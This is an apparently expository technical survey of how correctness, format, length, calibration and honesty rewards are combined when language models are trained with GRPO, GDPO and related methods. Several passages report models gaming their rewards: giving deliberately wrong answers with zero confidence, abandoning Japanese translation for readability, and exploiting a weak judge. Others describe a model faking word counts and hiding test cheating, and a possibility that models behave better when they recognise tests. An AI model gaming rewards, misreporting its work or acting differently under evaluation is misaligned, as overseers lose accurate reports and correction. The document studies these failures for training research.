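GDPO did better than GRPO on both goals, though its lead was smaller for the larger model. The training settings came from an earlier project that used GRPO, so they should not have put GRPO at a disadvantage. However, both rewards had a weight of 1, even though the correctness reward had a range six times as wide as the format reward's. Part of GDPO's lead may come from balancing the two rewards, which a developer could also do by hand, so a GRPO run with a larger format weight would have been a fairer comparison.

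Liu and colleagues attribute the 0 per cent in the third row to unstable training, but the difference in scale between the rewards may also explain it. When a group's outputs are equally correct and differ only in format, GRPO's division enlarges that difference into a full-sized advantage. Without the division, the difference is at most 1, while correctness differences in other groups can reach 6. The format reward may then be too weak to have an effect within 100 steps. Accuracy fell by only about one point, so a developer who watched accuracy alone would have missed the failure.

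### A weight sweep with a length limit

The second experiment tested whether the reward weights control behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems, with 16 outputs per problem. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for an output of at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and varied the length weight from 1 to 0.25.

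The length reward is much easier to earn than the correctness reward. In runs with equal weights on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness later recovered, more strongly under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

The next table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.4 per cent of the problems, and 85.6 per cent of its outputs were longer than 4,000 tokens.

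| Length reward paid for | Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO outputs over the limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO outputs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any short output | 1.00 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Any short output | 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| Any short output | 0.50 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| Any short output | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Short and correct outputs only | 1.00 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
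| Short and correct outputs only | 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| Short and correct outputs only | 0.50 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Short and correct outputs only | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

In the first four rows, lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long outputs by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it, and more than 95 per cent of outputs still stayed within the limit. Every model in these rows was less accurate on AIME than the untrained model. Accuracy fell only on hard problems. Averaged over five benchmarks, GDPO with a weight of 0.25 scored 69.3 per cent, up from 68.0 per cent before training. The accuracy differences between neighbouring rows are too small to interpret, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points.

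Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to maximise the easier reward unless the weights differ enough to make up for the difference in difficulty. One reason, in GRPO, is that a hard reward can stop affecting the advantage. When all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, only the length reward determines the advantage, whatever its weight. In GDPO, the weight still matters in such groups, but the correctness reward does nothing to counter the pressure towards shorter answers.

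### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

The last four rows of the table use a different length reward, which is 1 only if the output is both short and correct. With equal weights, a wrong short answer and a right long answer both total 1 under the original reward, but the wrong answer totals 0 under the new one. If all the answers to a problem are wrong, they all score 0, so the reward doesn't favor shorter ones. The training objective is still a single number, but it is no longer a weighted sum of separate scores for correctness and length.

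This change had a larger effect than any change of weight. Under GRPO, each cut in the length weight now raised both accuracy and the share of over-long outputs. Liu and colleagues say that the models behaved more predictably, which is true of the direction of the effect. The size of the effect was still uneven under GDPO. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 raised the over-long share from 12.3 to 31.9 per cent, but lowering it further to 0.25 added less than one percentage point.

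With the new reward and a weight of 1, GDPO beat the untrained model on accuracy and length. No GRPO run in the sweep matched GDPO's accuracy, and the closest one exceeded the length limit four times as often. This is better evidence for GDPO than the tool-calling result, because the sweep tested GRPO with four weights and two reward designs. However, the sweep gives only one figure for each setting and no measure of variation between training runs.

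Rewarding a secondary goal only when the main goal is met works if the secondary goal matters only in that case. For example, brevity can be rewarded only in correct answers, because a short wrong answer has little value. But honesty about a guess matters most when the answer is wrong, and a developer who rewarded it only in correct answers would remove the incentive in those cases.

A third experiment, on programming problems, suggests that the choice of rewards can matter more than the method of combining them. Training rewarded the models for passing tests and for code that was both short and correct. On one benchmark, CodeContests, 14.1 per cent of programs from the GRPO model and 13.2 per cent from the GDPO model failed to compile or crashed. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for running without errors, these figures fell to 3.9 and 2.5 per cent. Both models then passed 65.6 per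 cent of the tests, but 19.3 per cent of the GRPO model's outputs were too long, compared with 15.8 per cent of the GDPO model's.

### Rare failures under GDPO

Standardising each reward separately amplifies rare failures as well as rare successes. If one of 16 outputs breaks a formatting rule, the format reward gives it an advantage of −3.75 and each of the others 0.25. (Some software computes the spread slightly differently, which gives −3.87.)

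Now suppose eight of the 16 answers are right, including the one that breaks the rule. Both rewards are 0 or 1 and have equal weights. The GDPO column shows the advantages before the batch step, which rescales them but preserves their ratios.

| Output | Number of outputs | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, follows the rule | 7 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Wrong, follows the rule | 8 | −0.85 | −0.72 |
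| Right, breaks the rule | 1 | −0.85 | −2.78 |

GRPO treats the right answer that breaks the rule like a wrong answer, while GDPO penalises it almost four times as heavily as a wrong answer. A developer may want this if the rule is essential. But if the automatic checker has flagged the output by mistake, the resulting penalty outweighs the reward for a right answer. The largest possible penalty grows with the size of the group, from −1.5 with four outputs to −7.9 with 64.

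In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite case, in which success is rare. They trained a model to talk with a simulated dementia patient and rewarded each reply that reduced the patient's distress. Many replies in a group had no effect on the distress, so they tied at a reward of zero. If one reply succeeds, it raises the group's average reward, and standardising then gives all the tied replies a negative advantage.

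They therefore replace the standardised rewards with ranks, spaced evenly from −1 to 1. Tied outputs share the average of their ranks. A single failure among 16 outputs then gets −1 instead of −3.75. For a reward with only two values, the gap between success and failure is always about 1, however rare either is. Ranking such a reward is almost the same as subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so it removes the amplification but not the penalty on ties. If one output of 16 succeeds, the others still get −0.07 each, compared with −0.25 under standardising.

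### MO-GRPO, an earlier version

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed standardising each reward before adding them together, without GDPO's batch step. The paper proves that each of K uncorrelated rewards then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, regardless of the reward's original spread. This correlation is 0.71 for two rewards and 0.5 for four.

The clearest example is translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the readability score of a small Llama model rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs, a simple English paraphrase of the source, scored 0.99 for readability. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly, to 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy.

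Ichihara and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare the translations with those of the untrained model. For Llama, it chose the GRPO version over the untrained model's version 35.6 per cent of the time, and the MO-GRPO version 68.8 per cent of the time. For a Qwen model, it chose the MO-GRPO version 88.8 per cent of the time, although the accuracy score had not changed and readability had risen by only 0.01. Its choices must have depended on something that the two rewards barely measure, so they are weak evidence about how well MO-GRPO balances those rewards.

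GRPO without the division by the spread gave mixed results in translation. For Japanese, GPT-4o-mini rated its translations above those of ordinary GRPO with all three models tested. For Chinese, it did better than ordinary GRPO with one model and worse with the other. These results and the complete format failure in tool calling suggest that removing the division is not a reliable remedy.

### Weights that change during training

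Standardising puts rewards on a common scale but doesn't account for how much a model still has to learn about each one. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAW* that models learn rewards at different speeds and that GDPO doesn't solve this problem. In their tool-calling run with GRPO, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward rose mainly after that. Once a model has nearly mastered a reward, the remaining differences between outputs may be mostly noise, but GDPO scales them up to the same size as real differences in the other reward. In an example with four outputs, noise of 0.05 becomes an advantage of 1.41 and reverses the order of two outputs.

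SAW weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, over the batch. For a reward of 0 or 1 with success rate p, this is √((1 − p)/p), which equals 3 at a success rate of 10 per cent, 1 at 50 per cent and 0.1 at 99 per cent. The reward for a rule that the model follows 99 per cent of the time would therefore get about 9 per cent of the total weight when combined with a correctness reward that has a success rate of 50 per cent. This counteracts GDPO's amplification of rare failures, but it could also leave a safety rule with almost no influence on training, even if its rare violations are serious. Developers can prevent this by multiplying SAW's weights by their own priorities.

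The table shows overall accuracy on a newer version of the same tool-use benchmark.

| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.25% | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| 3 billion | 34.57% | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |

SAW helped in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. These gains are averages over four evaluation runs, which do not capture variation between training runs, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

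A small spread can also mean that a reward is precise. Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on a simple choice among 50 options, using three rewards that measured the same underlying value with different amounts of random error. The reward with the smallest spread was the most reliable, and GRPO learned from it slowly because the noisiest reward dominated. A batch's mean and spread are therefore not enough to distinguish a precise measurement from leftover noise.

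In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two methods for adjusting reward weights during training. They argue that fixed weights miss concave parts of the Pareto front and that goals which level off early keep taking up training effort. The first argument is less convincing, because random policies make the set of achievable average rewards convex, which leaves no concave parts to miss.

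The first method tracks the hypervolume, which is the size of the region of scores dominated by the best checkpoints so far. After each step, it computes 0.5 + 1.5 tanh(increase in hypervolume) and multiplies all rewards in the next step by this factor. The ratios between the rewards never change, although the approach's name suggests they do. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation as usual, the factor cancels and the method has no effect. With REINFORCE or RLOO, the factor acts somewhat like a learning rate that rises after progress.

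Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared the method with three sets of fixed weights under each of three algorithms. The method was better on all three goals in four of the nine comparisons. In one of those four, which used GRPO, accuracy was 85.0 per cent with the method and 83.2 per cent with fixed weights, and the average length was 619 tokens instead of 701. If the factor cancelled, these differences are due to chance, and the gains of similar size under the other algorithms could be too.

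The fixed weights had little effect on accuracy. Under GRPO, halving the accuracy weight from 0.5 to 0.25 raised accuracy only from 83.2 to 83.7 per cent. This agrees with the length experiment on DeepSeek-R1-7B.

Their second method does change the ratios. It uses the gradients to estimate how much learning each goal contributes to overall improvement, and shifts weight accordingly. Lu and colleagues report that it produced better trade-offs than all three fixed weightings on Qwen3-8B. But three is a small sample of the possible weightings for three goals, and a wider sweep might have found a better one.

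*APEX*, the image-generation project, standardises each reward separately, then weights it based on its share of the total gradient length, its conflict with other rewards, and its distance from the best known score. A reward with larger gradients gets more weight, whereas GradNorm would give it less. If the four rewards have equally long gradients and do not conflict, the largest weight can be at most 1.28 times the smallest. Unless the gradients differ greatly, most of the improvement over equal fixed weights may therefore come from the standardising.

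The project's summary score makes the improvement look larger than the separate results do. It multiplies the gains on the four goals, so one small gain lowers the product. The new method scored 4.49 and training with equal weights scored 0.41, even though equal weights led to more accurate text. A model trained only on the human-preference reward matched the new method's aesthetic score of 5.92, which suggests that some of the rewards overlap.

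### Drawing one reward for each prompt

Another way to avoid differences of scale is to draw one reward at random for each prompt and score all outputs with it alone. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this on a text-to-speech model in *FlowTTS-GRPO*, following an idea from the earlier PromptRL. The probability of drawing each reward replaces its weight. On average, this gives the same update as standardising all the rewards and adding them with those probabilities as weights, but each update is noisier because it uses less information per prompt.

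The results fit this analysis. The three rewards measured how closely a voice matched a sample, how intelligible the speech was and how good it sounded. With random assignment, the scores swung up and down early in training and then rose. They rose faster and more steadily when training used a weighted sum of the rewards, each divided by its spread in the batch. Sound quality had a larger spread than voice similarity. When Wang and colleagues left out the division, sound quality improved faster than under random assignment, and voice similarity improved more slowly.

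In this experiment, raising the weight on sound quality from 0.2 to 1.0 made sound quality improve faster and voice similarity improve more slowly. At 0.2, sound quality hardly improved. Changing the weights may have had a steady effect because both rewards, unlike the length limit in the mathematics runs, are graded scores, and neither reached its maximum early.

Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, also select rewards at random but train a separate copy of the model on each one. After a set number of steps, they average the copies' parameters and start again from the result. Selecting every reward and averaging after every step is equivalent to training on the weighted sum. Their theoretical bound, which assumes convex losses, weakens when each round uses fewer rewards.

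### Independent tests of GDPO

Two other groups have compared GDPO with GRPO, and their results are mixed. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, trained vision-language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to summarise an image as a list of relations and then answer a question from that list. The rewards covered the answer, the format and the brevity of the list. Accuracy was on average 2 per cent higher with GDPO than with GRPO.

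He and colleagues came closer to a replication by using the same two tool-calling rewards and Qwen2.5 models as the original experiment. GDPO beat GRPO by 1.3 points with the smaller model but lost by 0.7 points with the larger one, where Liu and colleagues had found GDPO ahead by 1.7 points. The two groups used different versions of the benchmark, and their scores for the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model were 31 and 18 per cent. The reversal therefore doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that GDPO's advantage in tool calling is small enough to depend on the set-up.

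Most of the other comparisons come from researchers testing their own methods, and none includes a weight sweep as thorough as the one Xin and colleagues ran for translation. The language models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. The main GDPO runs lasted only 100 to 500 steps. Longer runs could give different results, since GRPO's decline in the mathematics experiment appeared only after 400 steps.

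Many of the rewards were also unusually easy to check. A program can count tokens, run test cases or compare a final answer with a reference, but it can't as easily check whether a model truthfully reports how it reached that answer.

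## Experiments that reward honesty alongside correctness

Researchers who reward honesty mean at least three different things by it, and each needs a different kind of judge. Suppose a model fails to solve a math problem and guesses that the answer is 42.

| What the honesty term scores | An honest output in this case | What a judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting ignorance | "I don't know" | The right answer, and a way to recognise an abstention |
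| Stating calibrated confidence | 42, with a confidence of 10 per cent if such guesses are right one time in ten | The right answer |
| Reporting truthfully on conduct | 42, with a statement that the model guessed | A record of what the model did, or a good way to infer it |

A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, it could give a well-calibrated 10 per cent confidence in its guess but still present an invented derivation as its real working.

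### Admitting ignorance

TruthRL's three-way reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues compared it with a correctness-only reward, which gives −1 to everything except a right answer. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They then tested both models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives averages over the four question sets.

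| Model and setting | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, from memory | None | 32.1% | 14.8% | 53.1% |
| | Correctness only | 36.7% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| | Three-way reward | 31.0% | 48.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama, with documents | None | 37.7% | 8.2% | 54.1% |
| | Correctness only | 52.2% | 0.1% | 47.7% |
| | Three-way reward | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen, from memory | None | 22.7% | 15.9% | 61.4% |
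| | Correctness only | 28.6% | 0.8% | 70.6% |
| | Three-way reward | 18.6% | 68.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen, with documents | None | 38.6% | 14.9% | 46.5% |
| | Correctness only | 47.9% | 2.0% | 50.1% |
| | Three-way reward | 37.6% | 47.8% | 14.6% |

Correctness-only training produced the most right answers but almost eliminated abstentions, and in three of the four settings it also increased wrong answers. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half in all four settings, but it produced 6 to 10 percentage points fewer right answers than correctness-only training. Some loss is unavoidable, because a model that abstains whenever it is probably wrong gives up the guesses that would have been right.

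Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which allows a test of the threshold that theory predicts. The next table shows the results for Llama on CRAG with documents, with the correctness-only reward in the first row.

| Reward for abstaining | Predicted threshold for answering | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
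| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Abstentions increase with the threshold, as predicted. The answers that the extra abstentions replaced provide a stricter test. Between the first two rows, abstentions rise by 15.2 points and right answers fall by 2.6, so about 17 per cent of the replaced answers were right. This fits the theory, under which the model should give up answers with a 0 to 25 per cent chance of being right. Between the last two rows the figure is 63 per cent, which is also within the predicted range of 50 to 75. Between the middle rows it is only 13 per cent, below the predicted 25 to 50. But these are differences between separate training runs, and one more percentage point of lost right answers would have brought the middle figure to about 25 per cent.

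Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but they compare the models using a score that also gives 0 for abstaining. If the score instead gives half a mark for abstaining, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores about 52 and the model trained with a reward of 0 scores about 49. The best reward therefore depends on how much the developer values an abstention when the model is in use.

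The models abstained selectively. The Llama model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 84.5 per cent of the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method answered correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside its training data, it abstained on only 2.7 per cent and solved slightly more problems than before. By contrast, a model trained with a supervised method that teaches it to write "I don't know" on questions it had failed abstained on 91.3 per cent of GSM8K.

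### How a judge's mistakes move the threshold

A judge with a reference answer is hard to deceive about whether an answer is right, but its mistakes still affect training. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a rule-based checker, the model abstained on about 96 per cent of questions and gave no right answers. A likely reason is that the rules rejected right answers in unexpected wording. If a checker accepts only a share a of right answers, then under the three-way reward answering pays only when

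p > 1/(2a)

where p is the chance of being right. At a = 0.6, the threshold rises from 50 to 83 per cent. At a = 0.5 or less, the model should never answer.

The judge also doesn't check whether an abstention is truthful. A model that knows the answer but writes "I don't know" still receives 0, and the only deterrent is losing the chance to earn 1. The reward therefore measures caution more directly than honesty. The results under the language-model judge held up when two other models graded the same outputs, so they don't depend on one grader's quirks.

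### Why a confidence score need not reduce accuracy

An abstention reward teaches a model one threshold, whereas a stated confidence lets each user choose a threshold later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

c − (q − c)²

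where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The part after the minus sign is the Brier score, a penalty that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. A right answer at 90 per cent confidence earns 0.99, a wrong answer at 90 per cent earns −0.81, and a wrong answer at 10 per cent earns −0.01.

Suppose that an answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

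The last part is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining terms equal p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The same policy therefore gives both the highest accuracy and perfect calibration, and the two goals need not trade off.

This result depends on the weights. The Brier penalty alone is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong and has a stated confidence of zero, while the expected penalty is 0.16 for an answer with a 20 per cent chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 20 per cent. When the chance of being correct is below 50 per cent, the penalty therefore favours less accurate answers, and the correctness reward has to outweigh it. The next table gives the expected reward when the model states its true confidence.

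| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness weight 1, Brier | Correctness weight 0.5, Brier | Correctness weight 1, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With a correctness weight of 0.5, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than any attempt with less than a 50 per cent chance of success. Damani and colleagues derive a general condition for avoiding this. At some stated confidences, a right answer may incur a larger penalty than a wrong one, and the correctness weight must be at least as large as the biggest such difference. For the Brier score that difference is 1, so equal weights are enough.

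The last column uses the logarithmic score, which gives a loss of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This score also rewards truthful confidence, but −ln q grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite correctness weight satisfies the condition. At equal weights, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than any attempt with less than about a 65 per cent chance of success.

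Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a small prediction game in which the model could also give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic score, the model gave the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which made its calibration perfect and its accuracy zero. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4 per cent of the time. But a model trained with an exploitable reward doesn't always learn to exploit it. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, training with the logarithmic score reached an accuracy of 59.5 per cent.

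### Results with the Brier score

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. In two-thirds of the questions, they removed some of the paragraphs needed for the answer so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation because they thought this might help the model learn from cases of extreme overconfidence.

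Calibration error in the next table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with answers sorted into ten groups by confidence. The "other" columns are averages over six question sets not used in training.

| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other | Calibration error, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
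| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Brier only, on the whole output | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Brier only, on the confidence text | 62.0% | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.25 |

Adding the Brier term reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Training on mathematics gave a similar result: calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy from 72.9 to 72.7 per cent. The gain was smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

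A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence scores don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If this model had stated 62 per cent for every HotpotQA answer, its calibration error would have been close to zero and its Brier score 0.24. Its actual Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 after correctness-only training, so most of the improvement corresponds to lowering overall confidence to the right level. The model also learned some discrimination. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would assign higher confidence to the right one about 69 per cent of the time, whereas after correctness-only training it would do no better than chance.

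The fourth row of the table shows the exploit the theory predicts. Damani and colleagues started from the correctness-only model and continued training with the Brier reward alone. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. The Brier score depends on the answer key, so persuasive wording could not improve it, but the model could score well by choosing answers that were certain to be wrong.

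In the fifth row, the same reward applied only to the text where the model analysed and stated its confidence, not to the reasoning and answer before it. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0 per cent without any correctness reward.

Wei and colleagues correctly object that even a perfectly calibrated model gives false answers if it always answers, but a developer can withhold answers below a chosen confidence. It is harder to get calibrated confidence from a model trained to abstain. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. When they made it answer every question and state a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31.

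### Confessions with a separate reward

Reports on conduct are harder to score because an answer key may not show how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model. After answering, the model received an instruction to write a report, called a confession. The report had to list the instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and mention any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored only the confession. The answer was scored as usual for correctness, helpfulness, style and safety, and neither score affected the other.

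OpenAI chose this separation because a single reward for many goals can encourage a model to hide its faults. Suppose that a model cheats on a coding test and passes, which earns a correctness reward of 1. A truthful report would earn an honesty reward of w, but the grader would then notice the cheating and withdraw the 1. Reporting the cheating would therefore earn more than hiding it only if w were greater than 1. A weight that large would also make the other qualities of the answer count for less. If the developer scores the report separately, a truthful report earns more than a false one, regardless of what the answer earned.

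Separation also prevents the opposite problem, in which a model breaks rules to have something to confess, because the confession's reward does not reinforce the answer. However, both rewards still change the same parameters, so the amount of confession training acts as a weight that can still affect how the model answers.

In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote word counts after its sentences to make them look correct, but the first sentence, labeled as 12 words, did not have 12. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met this instruction.

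Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. As OpenAI defines it, this appears to be a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model had broken instructions in 20 per cent of cases, it would have left about a fifth of its violations unreported, compared with about 7 per cent if it had broken them in 60 per cent of cases. OpenAI attributes almost all the unreported violations to ambiguous instructions or to mistakes that the model had not noticed, and a separate reward can't make a model report mistakes it hasn't noticed.

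### Can a model deceive the judge of its confessions?

OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the weak judge when answering, so its accuracy rose according to that judge but fell according to a stronger one. Its confessions became more accurate over the same period, and by the end it confessed almost every time it had failed to comply.

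OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one coherent enough to pass the judge. The method depends on this assumption because the judge often has no independent record of whether the model complied, and can then reward only a convincing report. The assumption seems reasonable when the evidence is visible in the answer, as with the word counts, but less so when only the model has access to the relevant facts, or when a more capable model can easily write a coherent false account.

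A model that always confessed, even to faults it had not committed, would never miss a violation, so the rate of false confessions matters as much as the 4.4 per cent figure for missed violations. The reward for accurately assessing each instruction should discourage false confessions, but only if the judge detects them.

OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data. It also says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. A developer who wants to make the answers themselves more honest needs another form of training.

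### A small share of training on beneficial traits

Another OpenAI project, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), rewarded the answers directly. It replaced 5 per cent of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with artificial conversations about realistic dilemmas. The conversations covered 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, across 12 areas such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. In one, a user drafting a wellness article asked whether a medical trial the model had supposedly cited earlier was real. A good response had to retract the unverifiable claim and avoid inventing citations.

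The new model scored higher on 44 of 53 other evaluations than a model given the same amount of training on ordinary data alone, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that 30 of the improvements were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and that the model did significantly worse on three evaluations. It did at least as well on every capability test they ran, including science questions and software engineering.

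A 5 per cent share of the data acts roughly like a weight of 0.05, and this small implicit weight was enough to change behaviour broadly. Rewarding the traits improved scores on seven of ten representative evaluations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of the ten improved significantly, so the conversations alone do not explain the effect.

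The effective weight of the traits may have been larger than 5 per cent, since methods such as GRPO get no training signal from prompts whose outputs all earn the same reward. If half of the ordinary prompts gave no signal but all of the trait conversations did, the traits would account for 9.5 per cent of the prompts that gave a signal. The experiment tested only one share, so it doesn't show whether 1 per cent would have been enough or 20 per cent would have been better.

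A small share may work here because the trait rewards and the ordinary rewards apply to different conversations. A model can learn to solve one problem correctly and to retract a false claim in another. When two rewards score the same output and favour different behaviour, the one with a small weight may have little effect, just as training can raise an easier reward at the expense of correctness. So the result doesn't justify giving honesty a weight of 0.05 in every objective.

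A model could also learn to satisfy the written criteria without becoming more honest, for example by hedging or refusing more often. Refusals did increase, from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday conversations. But when neither model refused, the new model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. Another model, whose 5 per cent contained only health conversations, improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Because these tasks and their graders differed from those in training, the model can't have learned only what one grader rewards.

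Jagadeesh and colleagues could not rule out that the model behaved better because it recognised tests. On the 16 evaluations built from real user data, which the model is less likely to recognise as tests, the average improvement was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 points for the full set.

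## Experiments that mix policy-gradient, supervised and contrastive losses

Rewards for honesty and correctness can pass through the same policy-gradient loss, so a developer can put them on one scale by standardising them. Different kinds of loss have no common scale, as the mixed units in the four-term example showed. Their gradients also shrink at different points in training.

| Term | What its pull depends on | Early | Late | The pull ends when |
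|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1 minus the probability of the reference token | 0.70 at a probability of 30% | 0.10 at 90% | The model is certain of every token |
| Contrastive (DPO) | σ(−gap), where the gap is β times the model's gain in preference for the better example | 0.50 at a gap of 0 | 0.05 at a gap of 3 | Never, though it becomes tiny |
| Policy-gradient (GRPO, 8 outputs per prompt) | Share of groups that contain both right and wrong answers | 99% at a success rate of 50% | 8% at 99% | All outputs to a prompt score the same |

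A supervised loss on ordinary text never reaches zero, because a sentence can usually continue in several good ways. The loss therefore keeps pushing the model to copy the wording of its examples after it has learned everything useful from them. The policy-gradient loss is also noisier, since it depends on which outputs the model samples. Weights that balance the two losses in the first hundred steps may not balance them later.

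### A pretraining term that protects old skills

An early large-scale example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Reinforcement learning made the model better at following instructions but worse at several older tasks, such as reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI therefore added a supervised term on text from GPT-3's original training data. The model maximised

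E[ r − β log(π/π₀) ] + γ E[ log π(pretraining text) ]

with β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8. The table shows results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. For the first three tests, the prompt contained worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning only | With the pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading, F1 score) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic, F1 score) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
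| French to English (BLEU score) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| TruthfulQA (true answers) | 28.4% | 75.5% | 71.2% |

The pretraining term restored most of the lost skill but made the large model slightly less truthful. The drop was much larger in the smallest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning alone raised that model's share of true answers from 31.2 to 54.6 per cent, and adding the pretraining term lowered it to 29.7 per cent. A developer who chose γ by measuring only the lost skills would have missed this drop.

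OpenAI swept γ, the weight on the pretraining loss, on the smallest model. Values of 20 or more restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP, the two tests used for tuning, but the reward fell as γ rose. A value of 27.8 worked reasonably well at every model size, and human ratings hardly depended on γ. Even raising the KL penalty to β = 2, a hundred times its usual value, did not fully restore the scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty acts only on the model's answers to the training prompts, whereas the pretraining term acts directly on the kind of text that the model was forgetting.

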